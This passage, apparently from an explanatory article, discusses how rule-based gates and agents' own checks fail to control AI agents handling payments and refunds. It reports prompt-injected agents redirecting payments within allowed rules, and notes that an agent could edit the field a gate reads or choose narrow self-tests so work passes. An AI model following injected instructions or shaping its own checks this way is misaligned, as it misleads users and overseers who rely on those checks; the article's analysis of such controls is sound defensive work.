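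The condition may also fail to capture what the shop meant. One of Yu and colleagues' rules allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or dealt with before. It blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent sent the money the attacker had asked for to a different account already in the user's history. The rule allowed these payments even though the user hadn't asked for them.

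A logged result can also be false. If the payment system mislabels C2 as a duplicate, the gate will let the refund through every time. The agent may cause the error if it can edit the field that the gate reads, or if the check is a test that the agent wrote.

Agents' own checks are weak evidence of success. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that type commands to complete tasks such as repairing a program or setting up a server. For each run, they used language models to find when the agent first had a complete solution and to classify the result of the agent's checks on it. They then rebuilt that solution in a fresh environment and graded it with the benchmark's official tests.

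The agents checked their work in 99.5% of runs. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time. But the checks caught only 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and only 51.5% of the solutions that passed were correct, compared with 31.9% of all first solutions. Solutions that passed were correct more often for Claude Opus 4.8 (67.3%) and GPT-5.5 (64.2%), although GPT-5.5's checks caught fewer than half of its wrong solutions.

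If a harness released these first solutions only when the agent's own check passed, the release would depend completely on the check, but about half of the released work would be wrong. Blocking work after a failed check would be much safer, though it wouldn't fix the problem, since the agents repaired only 49.4% of the errors they detected.

Many of the passes may have come from checks that were too narrow. Luo and colleagues counted a check as passed if it confirmed whatever it tested, even if it tested only whether a file existed. Their labels are also imperfect. In a small calibration set, the three models that assigned them agreed fully with human-reviewed labels in only 77% to 87% of cases. Even so, if a gate requires an agent to pass a check but lets the agent choose it, the agent could choose one that is just as narrow. For C2, the shop should choose the check itself and try it on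 charges it knows aren't duplicates.
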